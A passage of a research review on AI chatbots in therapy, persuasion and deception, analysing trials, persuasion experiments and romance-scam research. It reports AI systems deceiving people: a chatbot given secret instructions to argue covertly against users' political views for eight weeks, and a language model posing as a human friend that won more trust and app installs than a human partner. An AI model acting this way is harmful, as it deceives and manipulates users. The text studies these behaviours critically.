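where the standard error measures how imprecise the estimate is. The multiplier is about 2 when there are many studies. It rises steeply when there are few, because a handful of studies is a poor guide to how much results vary. The published interval and significance level imply a standard error of about 0.14 and a multiplier of about 8. With a multiplier of 2, the interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 and exclude zero. The three studies didn't noticeably disagree with one another, but three is too few to rely on that agreement.

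Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of chatbot directly and found language models ahead by 0.1 on depression, with an interval from 0.57 behind to 0.75 ahead. Given that range, either kind could have a clear advantage.

The two sets of studies also differed in what they tested. Of the five language-model studies that measured anxiety, two tested chatbots that prepared patients for surgery and one tested a chatbot for breastfeeding mothers. Easing a patient's worry about an anaesthetic by explaining it clearly is different from treating an anxiety disorder. The comparison groups differed too. In three of those five studies, the comparison group had help from nurses or doctors, while many studies of rule-based chatbots used a comparison group that received no treatment.

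Even the significant result for rule-based chatbots is modest. They reduced depression more than no treatment did (0.29), but Du and colleagues couldn't show that they worked better than self-help reading, which costs less to produce.

### Woebot with and without a language model

A fairer comparison would give similar people the same therapy and change only the technology. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. In October 2023, they randomly assigned 160 American adults to use one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks. Both versions used the same programme of exercises, but one was rule-based and the other used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early language model. Software checked everything the user and the model wrote before passing it to the other.

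When a user described a problem, Woebot restated it and asked if it had understood. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood correctly in 286 of 292 cases (98 percent), compared with 178 of 258 (69 percent) for the rule-based version. Yet users of both versions reported almost the same satisfaction (23.5 and 24.0 on a standard questionnaire) and the same bond with the program after two weeks (3.9 out of 5).

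Participants may not have been able to tell which version they had. When they had to choose between the two, about two-thirds of each group thought they were using the generative one, so most of the generative group guessed correctly and most of the rule-based group did not.

The trial was too small to show that the bond was really equal. With about 80 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point. It also didn't report whether anyone's symptoms improved, and all of its authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for it. The language model was weak by today's standards, and the strict controls kept it from saying much that the rule-based version wouldn't. (They didn't stop everything. When a user reported feeling hungover, the program replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".)

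Even so, this is the best evidence here that a chatbot can become much better at understanding what people tell it without making them feel any closer to it.

### Therabot, ChatMind and ChatGPT

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, relies much more heavily on its language model, which its developers fine-tuned on therapy dialogues written with experts. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, mostly through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

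Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in people with depression who used Therabot, a figure that includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* compares both groups on a 27-point depression scale. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group. Being given Therabot therefore reduced scores by an extra 3.5 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. That is a substantial effect, though the waiting-list group improved more than two-fifths as much as the Therabot group. After eight weeks, the difference between the groups was 3.7 points.

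The trial had no rule-based group, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the language model. Regular exercises, daily reminders or the expectation of help might have produced much of it, and participants knew whether they were getting treatment. About 27 percent were already receiving other treatment. Staff also read the program's replies after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

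In a smaller trial, Kuta tested whether a chatbot designed for therapy works better than an ordinary one. Kuta assigned 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment to ChatMind, a therapy app based on a language model, to ChatGPT or to no chatbot. After three weeks, ChatMind had reduced depression on the same 27-point scale by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and ChatGPT had reduced it by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

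ChatMind's structured sessions gave no detectable advantage over telling ChatGPT about one's troubles, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. Only 39 percent of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group. Because the remaining group did nothing, the benefit could have come from setting aside time three times a week to describe a problem. Adding a group that did the same with ELIZA would have been a simple way to test this.

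None of these trials randomly assigned people to a rule-based chatbot or a language model and then compared their symptoms. The Woebot trial included both groups but had no results on symptoms, and the Therabot and ChatMind trials measured symptoms without a rule-based group. It is reasonable to believe that both kinds of chatbot can help somewhat with depression compared with doing nothing, but nobody has yet shown that language models help more.

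### The argument from the ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is a standard objection to the Turing test, since people who readily credit simple programs with a mind are poor judges of machines. It is equally relevant when someone claims that a language model understands people because they feel understood by it. As an argument, it has five steps:

1. Some people felt understood by ELIZA.
2. ELIZA understood nothing they said.
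3. People can therefore feel understood by a program that understands nothing.
4. If people can have this feeling whether or not a program understands them, the feeling is no evidence that it does.
5. The fact that people feel understood by a language model is therefore no evidence that it understands them.

The second step holds by Weizenbaum's standard, because ELIZA couldn't draw valid conclusions from what it was told. The first step has surprisingly little support. The best-known case is a secretary who asked for privacy, and she may have had other reasons for asking. The Turing test adds little, because a person who mistakes ELIZA for a rude human does not feel understood by it. The rule-based Woebot is better evidence for something close to the third step. Its users felt as much of a bond with it as users of the generative version did, although it failed to restate nearly a third of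 their problems correctly.

The fourth step goes too far. A smoke alarm that sometimes reacts to toast is still some evidence of a fire, provided that it sounds more often when there is one. The same holds for feelings:

odds after = odds before × P(feels understood | program understands) / P(feels understood | program does not)

Suppose that 60 percent of users feel understood by a program that follows what they say, and 50 percent feel understood by one that doesn't. The ratio is 1.2, so if someone thought a program was equally likely to be either kind, learning that a user felt understood would raise their estimate that it follows what users say from 50 to about 55 percent. The user's feeling would be no evidence only if the two percentages were equal. ELIZA shows that some users feel understood by a program that doesn't follow what they say, but a few anecdotes can't show that this happens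 equally often with both kinds of program.

A general feeling of being understood is weak evidence about a program, because other things can easily produce that feeling. In the label experiments, people found identical words more empathic when they thought a human had written them. A specific judgment is more informative. Woebot's users reported the same bond with both versions, but their answers differed clearly between the two when they judged how accurately each had restated their problem.

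The argument therefore shows that users' feeling that a chatbot "really gets" them is not enough to conclude that it understands them, whether the chatbot is ELIZA or a language model. It also weakens any measure that depends on how a reply strikes the reader, including empathy ratings and, to some extent, LLM judges' verdicts. Such ratings are still good evidence of how people feel, which is what matters if the aim is to comfort them.

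ELIZA and a language model may make people feel understood by entirely different means. The fact that both produce this feeling therefore does not show that language models understand nothing, and one has to examine the programs to find out whether they work differently.

Tests with an answer key also remain valid, because their scores don't depend on anybody's feelings. Language models can often say which of two restaurants a user mentioned in March, or whether an employee would feel relief when an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and ELIZA could not. Even if language models do this by some cleverer trick, a trick that keeps giving correct answers to new questions is a useful ability. The stronger objections to these tests, such as leaked questions and debatable answers, apply to any exam.

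Weizenbaum's example of a man who says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife can be used to test both older chatbots and language models. The test checks whether a program detects the contradiction, which doesn't require judging whether it has an inner life. The models in the BEAM benchmark almost always missed contradictions of this kind, so ELIZA, which had no way to detect them, would have done only slightly worse.

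## Whether memory and rapport make a chatbot more persuasive

A person who feels understood by a chatbot may be more willing to accept its opinions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) defines persuasion as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication, which includes honest argument as well as manipulation. It distinguishes persuasion from reliance, which means following a program's advice in a decision. Someone can take a chatbot's advice about which phone to buy without changing any opinion, or adopt its view of a tax without acting on it. Agreeing to a chatbot's request after a week of friendly chat differs from both, since people may comply without being convinced.

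Most experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare those whose chatbot tried to persuade them with those who had no such conversation:

persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in the comparison group

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that a companion could be more persuasive than an ordinary language model because it knows its users intimately and they are attached to it. Memory gives a chatbot facts about the user that it can use to tailor its arguments, and tailored arguments change more minds. Emotional skill makes the user trust the chatbot, and people are more easily persuaded by someone they trust. For instance, if a user had once explained why she gave up meat, a chatbot could defend a tax on beef by appealing to those reasons as a friend would.

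### Tailored arguments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of tailoring. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Some of the models received the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Others also received nine personal details, such as age, gender and party.

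| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Persuasion-specific training, open models | 2.32 |
| Persuasion-specific training, commercial models | 0.63 |

No way of using personal information added more than one point. The figures for persuasion-specific training come from the more successful of two methods, in which the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This worked much better than using personal information in open models but only slightly better in commercial ones, perhaps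 because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Telling the model to use facts produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experiences, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

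In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same instruction to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 points. The instruction may therefore raise persuasiveness less reliably than the 19-model average suggests.

Smaller experiments on tailoring have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, showed people either a generic message from GPT-4 or one adapted to their traits and beliefs. Both changed opinions on immigration and schools, and the adapted message was not clearly better. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so it would probably have missed an advantage of 0.43 points. Yazan and colleagues describe other work in which GPT-4, when given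 personal information about people, persuaded them better than human opponents did. They also describe a set of election experiments in which tailoring looked like the most effective strategy, but when the researchers added a comparison group without tailoring, they found no significant difference.

Simulated people seem easier than real people to persuade using personal information. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to persuade simulated clients, the models did clearly better when they had a client's full profile. A simulated client has to behave as its profile describes, so a persuader with the profile can largely predict how the client will respond. Real people are harder to predict from a list of facts about them.

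These results don't rule out a larger benefit from months of memory. The profiles contained only a starting opinion and nine demographic details, while a long conversation history might also include what a user fears or whom she admires. But even a chatbot with no profile can adapt to her objections as she raises them, which may be why a profile adds so little to its persuasiveness.

### Debaters and canvassers

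An AI system can already be more persuasive than skilled people, even with no history with its listeners. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI system, without being told which. Most conversations were about ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to do research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini.

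| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

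The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

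The number of claims also accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, though this is a correlation. The limit on length and speed also changed more than the number of facts. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 7. Lost rapport could therefore explain part of the drop in persuasion.

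The human conversations give some further evidence against that explanation. In 71 percent of them, persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, although persuaders chose their own approach and may have picked whichever suited them.

The AI also did better than human canvassers at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Donors rated Claude as both more informative and more empathetic than the canvassers, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two qualities.

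Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. The experiments therefore show that an AI system can be very persuasive without memory or an established relationship, but they don't show whether either would make it more persuasive.

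### Memory switched on and off

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied the chatbot's memory directly. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group and a profile based on a long questionnaire for another. For the rest, it started afresh each day.

People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. Someone who studied only the chatbot with memory could easily have credited memory with an effect that came from daily contact.

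Personalisation didn't make people more willing to take advice either. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the comparison group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember at that point, so the cause was probably its instructions to personalise replies. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, but not significantly faster with memory.

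The only sign of greater influence came from a task at the end, in which people could accept the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations) but no more of the impossible ones. However, accepting plausible suggestions is sensible, and this was one of many comparisons the researchers made without correcting for the chance of a false positive.

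A longer experiment also found little effect of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. Half the models could draw on the person's earlier chats. Users rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had access to those chats and 33 when it didn't. Memory shifted ratings of the model about 3 points away from "tool" and toward "friend", but had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

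The two experiments undercut the assumption that memory alone creates the closeness that is supposed to make people easier to persuade. Neither tested whether memory helps a chatbot change someone's political opinions.

### Warmth, trust and advice

Tone had a clearer effect than memory in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added some multiple of it as the model wrote:

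h ← h + λv

Here h is the model's activations, v is the direction and λ is the dose, which ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (intensely friendly). The method resembles activation capping, but it shifts every reply by a fixed amount instead of setting a minimum.

A warm tone can evidently create a bond, but it increased reliance only slightly. The friendlier versions raised the feeling of being understood by 10 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones. Reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information, rose by 2.7 points. Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose of friendliness, around 0.5, and the most intense version put some people off. The friendlier versions seemed 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

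The conversation topic mattered more. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, possibly because personal conversations give people more advice they can act on.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) also found that warmth, competence and empathy each made people feel closer to a model. Warmth had roughly three times the effect of empathy. But feeling close to someone doesn't always mean accepting what they say.

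Yazan and colleagues tested persuasion itself. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an imaginary city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants said how confident they were in the experts, then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. Everyone heard the same arguments, but the assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, and it either explained the arguments in general terms or related them to the person's work, studies or hobbies.

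The neutral assistant with general explanations was the most persuasive. The differences from it, in points of lost confidence in the experts, were approximately:

difference = −7.2 × warm − 7.1 × tailored + 11.3 × warm × tailored

"Warm" and "tailored" are each 1 if the assistant had that feature and 0 if it didn't. Warmth alone made the assistant 7.2 points less persuasive, and tailoring alone 7.1 points less. With both, the difference was −7.2 − 7.1 + 11.3 = −3.0, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

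The result may apply more to clumsy warmth and tailoring than to the way a good friend talks. The warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis, and the tailored one announced that it would explain things using the person's background. A skilled persuader would probably do neither. Still, many chatbots write like this, and the experiment shows that it can backfire.

It also suggests that different kinds of trust have different effects. People who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less. But the researchers measured trust after the conversation, so being persuaded may have changed how much people trusted the assistant.

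The assistant had a large effect on decisions whatever its style. Between 54 and 60 percent of people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Even an assistant that was neither warm nor personal could persuade people to overrule the experts, at least about a fictional city.

Rapport may help more with habits. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach with different levels of empathy over six weeks. People had trouble telling the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more useful. Yet the empathetic versions were associated with larger increases in daily steps and faster growth in people's intentions to follow the coach's advice. With only 13 participants,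 the study is weak evidence of an effect, but it justifies a larger trial.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a friendly icebreaker increased the change in people's attitudes to their eating habits when another AI agent in the conversation was persuaded, but gave no significant benefit otherwise.

A chatbot doesn't need a language model to influence habits. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older exercise chatbots with fixed scripts and workflows raised activity by an average of 735 steps a day. A scripted coach can remind someone to walk every morning, but it would do much worse in a political argument, where its writers would have to foresee each objection and prepare facts to answer it.

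### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments paid people to have a particular conversation. In ordinary use, a chatbot that was meant to promote a policy would have to wait for the subject to come up or raise it without arousing suspicion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such a chatbot persuades people.

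The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Users could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Those who already used another chatbot could give the new one a document from it describing their preferences. For four weeks, everyone used the service for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

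The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject arose naturally.
- The open group (632 people) used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.
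- The comparison group (1,106 people) used the ordinary chatbot and had a final conversation about autumn.

Basic income was a favourable choice for the persuaders because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or automation. Still, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end that share had risen to 60 percent.

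Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while one open conversation moved them by about half a point (0.36 standard deviations). In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

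People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would also risk losing more users.

### Allowing for people who never met the topic

The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including the 40 percent whose chatbot never mentioned basic income. A rough correction divides the effect by the share who met the topic:

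0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

This assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never came across the topic, so that the other 60 percent account for the entire change. That seems safe, since a chatbot can hardly change someone's view of basic income without mentioning it. The result is an average for those 60 percent, so it doesn't show how the instructions would affect people who talk about the subject every day.

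The corrected effect is still less than a sixth of that of one open conversation. Missed exposure could explain the whole gap only if about 9 percent of the covert group (0.034 / 0.36) had encountered the topic.

Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people whose chatbot had argued the side it was told to argue. The secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, and the corrected effect is 0.068. The upper end of its 95 percent interval is 0.136, well below 0.305, the lower end of the interval for the open conversation.

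One reason for the remaining gap is that the covert messages were short. The sentences mentioning basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the evidence that people respond to large amounts of information. But people whose earlier chats offered more openings for the topic received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further, so repeating a brief remark doesn't seem to have the same effect as a sustained argument.

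Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the survey measured its effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks before. Among people who had a suitable opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the corrected effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. These people weren't a random sample, but the figure suggests that the effect fading over time explains some of the gap.

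An earlier test on the same service shows that hidden instructions can work when the conversation stays on the subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The main obstacle to covert persuasion may therefore be getting people into a real conversation about the topic.

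### Trusted companions and personal decisions

The field experiment doesn't measure how much memory or familiarity adds to persuasion. All three groups used a service with the same personal features, so memory didn't vary between them. The open argument came from an unfamiliar chatbot in the survey, not the assistant that people had used for twelve weeks.

The closest evidence comes from the covert group, where persuasion moved people who had trusted the service beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. This difference could easily be chance, and people who trust a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the same open argument from an assistant they had used for months or from one that was new to them, with memory on for some and off for others.

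Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot every evening for a year may also trust it far more than these voters trusted a research chatbot after a month. Only some users form such bonds, so even a strong effect on those users might not show up in an average over thousands of people.

We also can't infer much about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, from an opinion about basic income. Users raise these subjects themselves, so a chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring them up, and users may have few other sources of advice. The outcome also affects them directly, which could make them more careful or more suggestible.

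Moral judgements may be easier to shift than opinions on policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations could change moral judgements among 53 people. Participants liked the persuading chatbot no more than an ordinary one and found it no more convincing, so the change apparently didn't depend on special rapport.

The evidence on users' decisions about a companion itself comes mainly from their own accounts. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman recalls deciding to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". Her account can't show how common this is, or whether an equally emotional farewell from a chatbot she barely knew would also have made her hesitate.

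## Deception over long conversations

Deceiving someone means making them believe something false, other than by an honest mistake, while manipulating someone means using their feelings or weaknesses to steer what they do. Romance scammers do both when they invent a person and then make the victim feel guilty for doubting her. But either can occur alone. A companion app that pleads with a lonely user to stay is manipulative even if the user knows it is software. The chatbot that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks deceived its users about its purpose, whether or not its arguments were true.

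A program can deceive without intentions of its own, because the intention can belong to the people who set it up, but it does have to keep up the pretence. In the Turing test, the pretence had to last a few minutes, and the interrogators knew that one witness was a machine. A scam victim has no such warning, but the pretence may have to last for weeks.

### Flirting programs before language models

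In December 2007 a Russian website advertised CyberLover, a program that would flirt in chat rooms for its owner. According to eWEEK's *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), a Reuters story, the site claimed that CyberLover could chat up ten women at once and get their phone numbers. It also claimed that no woman had yet noticed she was talking to a program. PC Tools, an Australian security software firm, warned that fraudsters could use CyberLover to collect personal details. An employee of the site replied that the program collected only what people chose to reveal.

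Both companies had a product to sell, CyberLover was not yet on the market, and the story mentions no victims. According to InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* (2007), the program's makers also claimed it could start up to ten relationships in 30 minutes, but even if true, that covers at most the first half hour of each relationship.

The evidence from dating sites is better. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2014), reached a settlement with JDI Dating, an English company that used computer-generated profiles to sell subscriptions. JDI told new members that an interested single nearby had sent them a "wink", and members had to subscribe before they could communicate with the sender. According to the FTC, JDI called these profiles "Virtual Cupids". The company had to pay $616,165 in redress.

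Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, did this on a far larger scale. After hackers released its data and source code in 2015, the reporter Annalee Newitz found more than 70,000 fake female profiles. Programs used these profiles to contact men and had opened chats with about 11 million of them, according to Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. The programs picked at random from greetings such as "hi there" and "so what brings you here?", then sent a stock line or two about themselves. Newitz found no further dialogue in the code and thought the program most likely then urged the man to buy credits. If he had paid $250 for a "guaranteed affair", the program seems to have passed the conversation to an outside partner, which probably supplied a real person.

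The company behind Ashley Madison admitted in 2016 that it had used bots. Morris (2016), in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them*, cites internal documents in which 80 percent of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. An Ernst & Young report confirmed that programs had impersonated women, and according to NDTV (2016), the company shut down the last of the fake profiles in late 2015. The FTC instead describes fake profiles created by staff who posed as female users. The accounts are compatible, because the leaked files suggest that employees made the profiles and software then sent messages from many of them.

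These programs could not sustain a conversation, but they didn't need to. A man on Ashley Madison had to pay to reply, so a line or two was enough to get his money. A fraud that takes the money only after weeks of friendship needs a person or program that can answer whatever the victim says.

### Inside the scam compounds

Romance-baiting, often called pig butchering, is a fraud of this slower kind. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text, often for months, and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminal syndicates run much of the business from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims.

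In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models could replace those workers. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and five people who had lost money to the scam. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

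The researchers divide the scam into three stages:

1. In the hook, a worker sends "accidental" messages to large numbers of people, finds out the age, job and investment experience of those who answer, and drops the poor prospects.
2. In the line, the worker chats with the victim every day for weeks or months, asking about meals and sleep, offering sympathy and occasionally mentioning a successful investment.
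3. In the sinker, a senior colleague takes over. The victim makes small profits on the fake platform, invests more, and then meets invented fees and account freezes when trying to withdraw.

Staff in the first two stages spend their time on conversation, much of it scripted. They made up 87 percent of the workforce, according to the paper's abstract, but that figure comes from a single operation in Myanmar with about 300 people.

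From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, improve their tone or get a draft reply based on the chat so far. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once. None described a model building a victim's trust by itself. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper, and Greenberg (2026) adds in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that gangs sometimes collect ransoms for their workers.

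The interviewees came through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so their interviews can't establish how common each practice is across the industry. But a separate source, OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), describes much the same practices. The company banned a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that mainly translated chat messages between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Some targets recognised the scam and told them to go away, but other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars.

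### A week of texting with two strangers

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could handle the trust-building stage of a scam alone. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was a language model. The conversations were friendly but not romantic, and both partners followed a plan based on scammers' handbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

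Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI partner's messages, but it depended on other software for memory and timing. That software used a rolling-summary memory system, which stored summaries of earlier days and gave them to the model along with the latest messages. It also controlled when the partner replied, started a conversation or went offline for the night.

The AI partner sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, then apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. A system that poses as a human can pass off its lapses as human ones, so it may not need as reliable a memory as an assistant does.

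Afterwards, the 22 participants who finished rated both partners on questionnaires about trust and connection. The AI averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally.

| Questionnaire | AI's lead (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
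| Reliability | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in an online partner | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.007 |

(The paper labels the middle column as correlations, but the numbers fit the p-values only if they are differences in standard deviations.)

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, which includes feeling free to confide in the partner. One participant called the AI "a very good listener". About 46 percent installed the app the AI suggested, while 18 percent installed the one the human suggested.

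Only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was a machine. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as when scam victims suddenly see all the warning signs. But participants couldn't have identified the machine by hindsight alone. They must have noticed differences between the partners during the week without concluding that one was an AI, and a warning at the start might have been enough for them to reach that conclusion.

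### Objections to the comparison

The trust result is reasonably reliable for such a small study because each person rated both partners. But based on the published figures, the true lead could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

The result on the app is weaker. With 22 people, the percentages correspond to about ten installations for the AI and four for the human. The paper calls the AI's rate "significantly higher" but reports no test. Since everyone received both requests, only people who agreed to one and refused the other can show a difference. Call the number who installed only the AI's app b and the number who installed only the human's app c. If the partner made no difference, each of these people would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a tossed coin, so

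p = 2 × P(at most c heads in b + c tosses)

Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, so b is six more than c. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then b is 6, c is 0 and p is 0.03. If just one of them refused the AI's app, then b is 7, c is 1 and p is 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The percentages don't show which of these happened.

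The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have written. Gressel and colleagues used different apps because two identical requests might have aroused suspicion, but many people would try a program written by a friend sooner than a game. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have shown how much this mattered.

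Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the human partners came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training. They did the texting as part of their ordinary work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their targets. A skilled and desperate person might have matched or beaten the AI.

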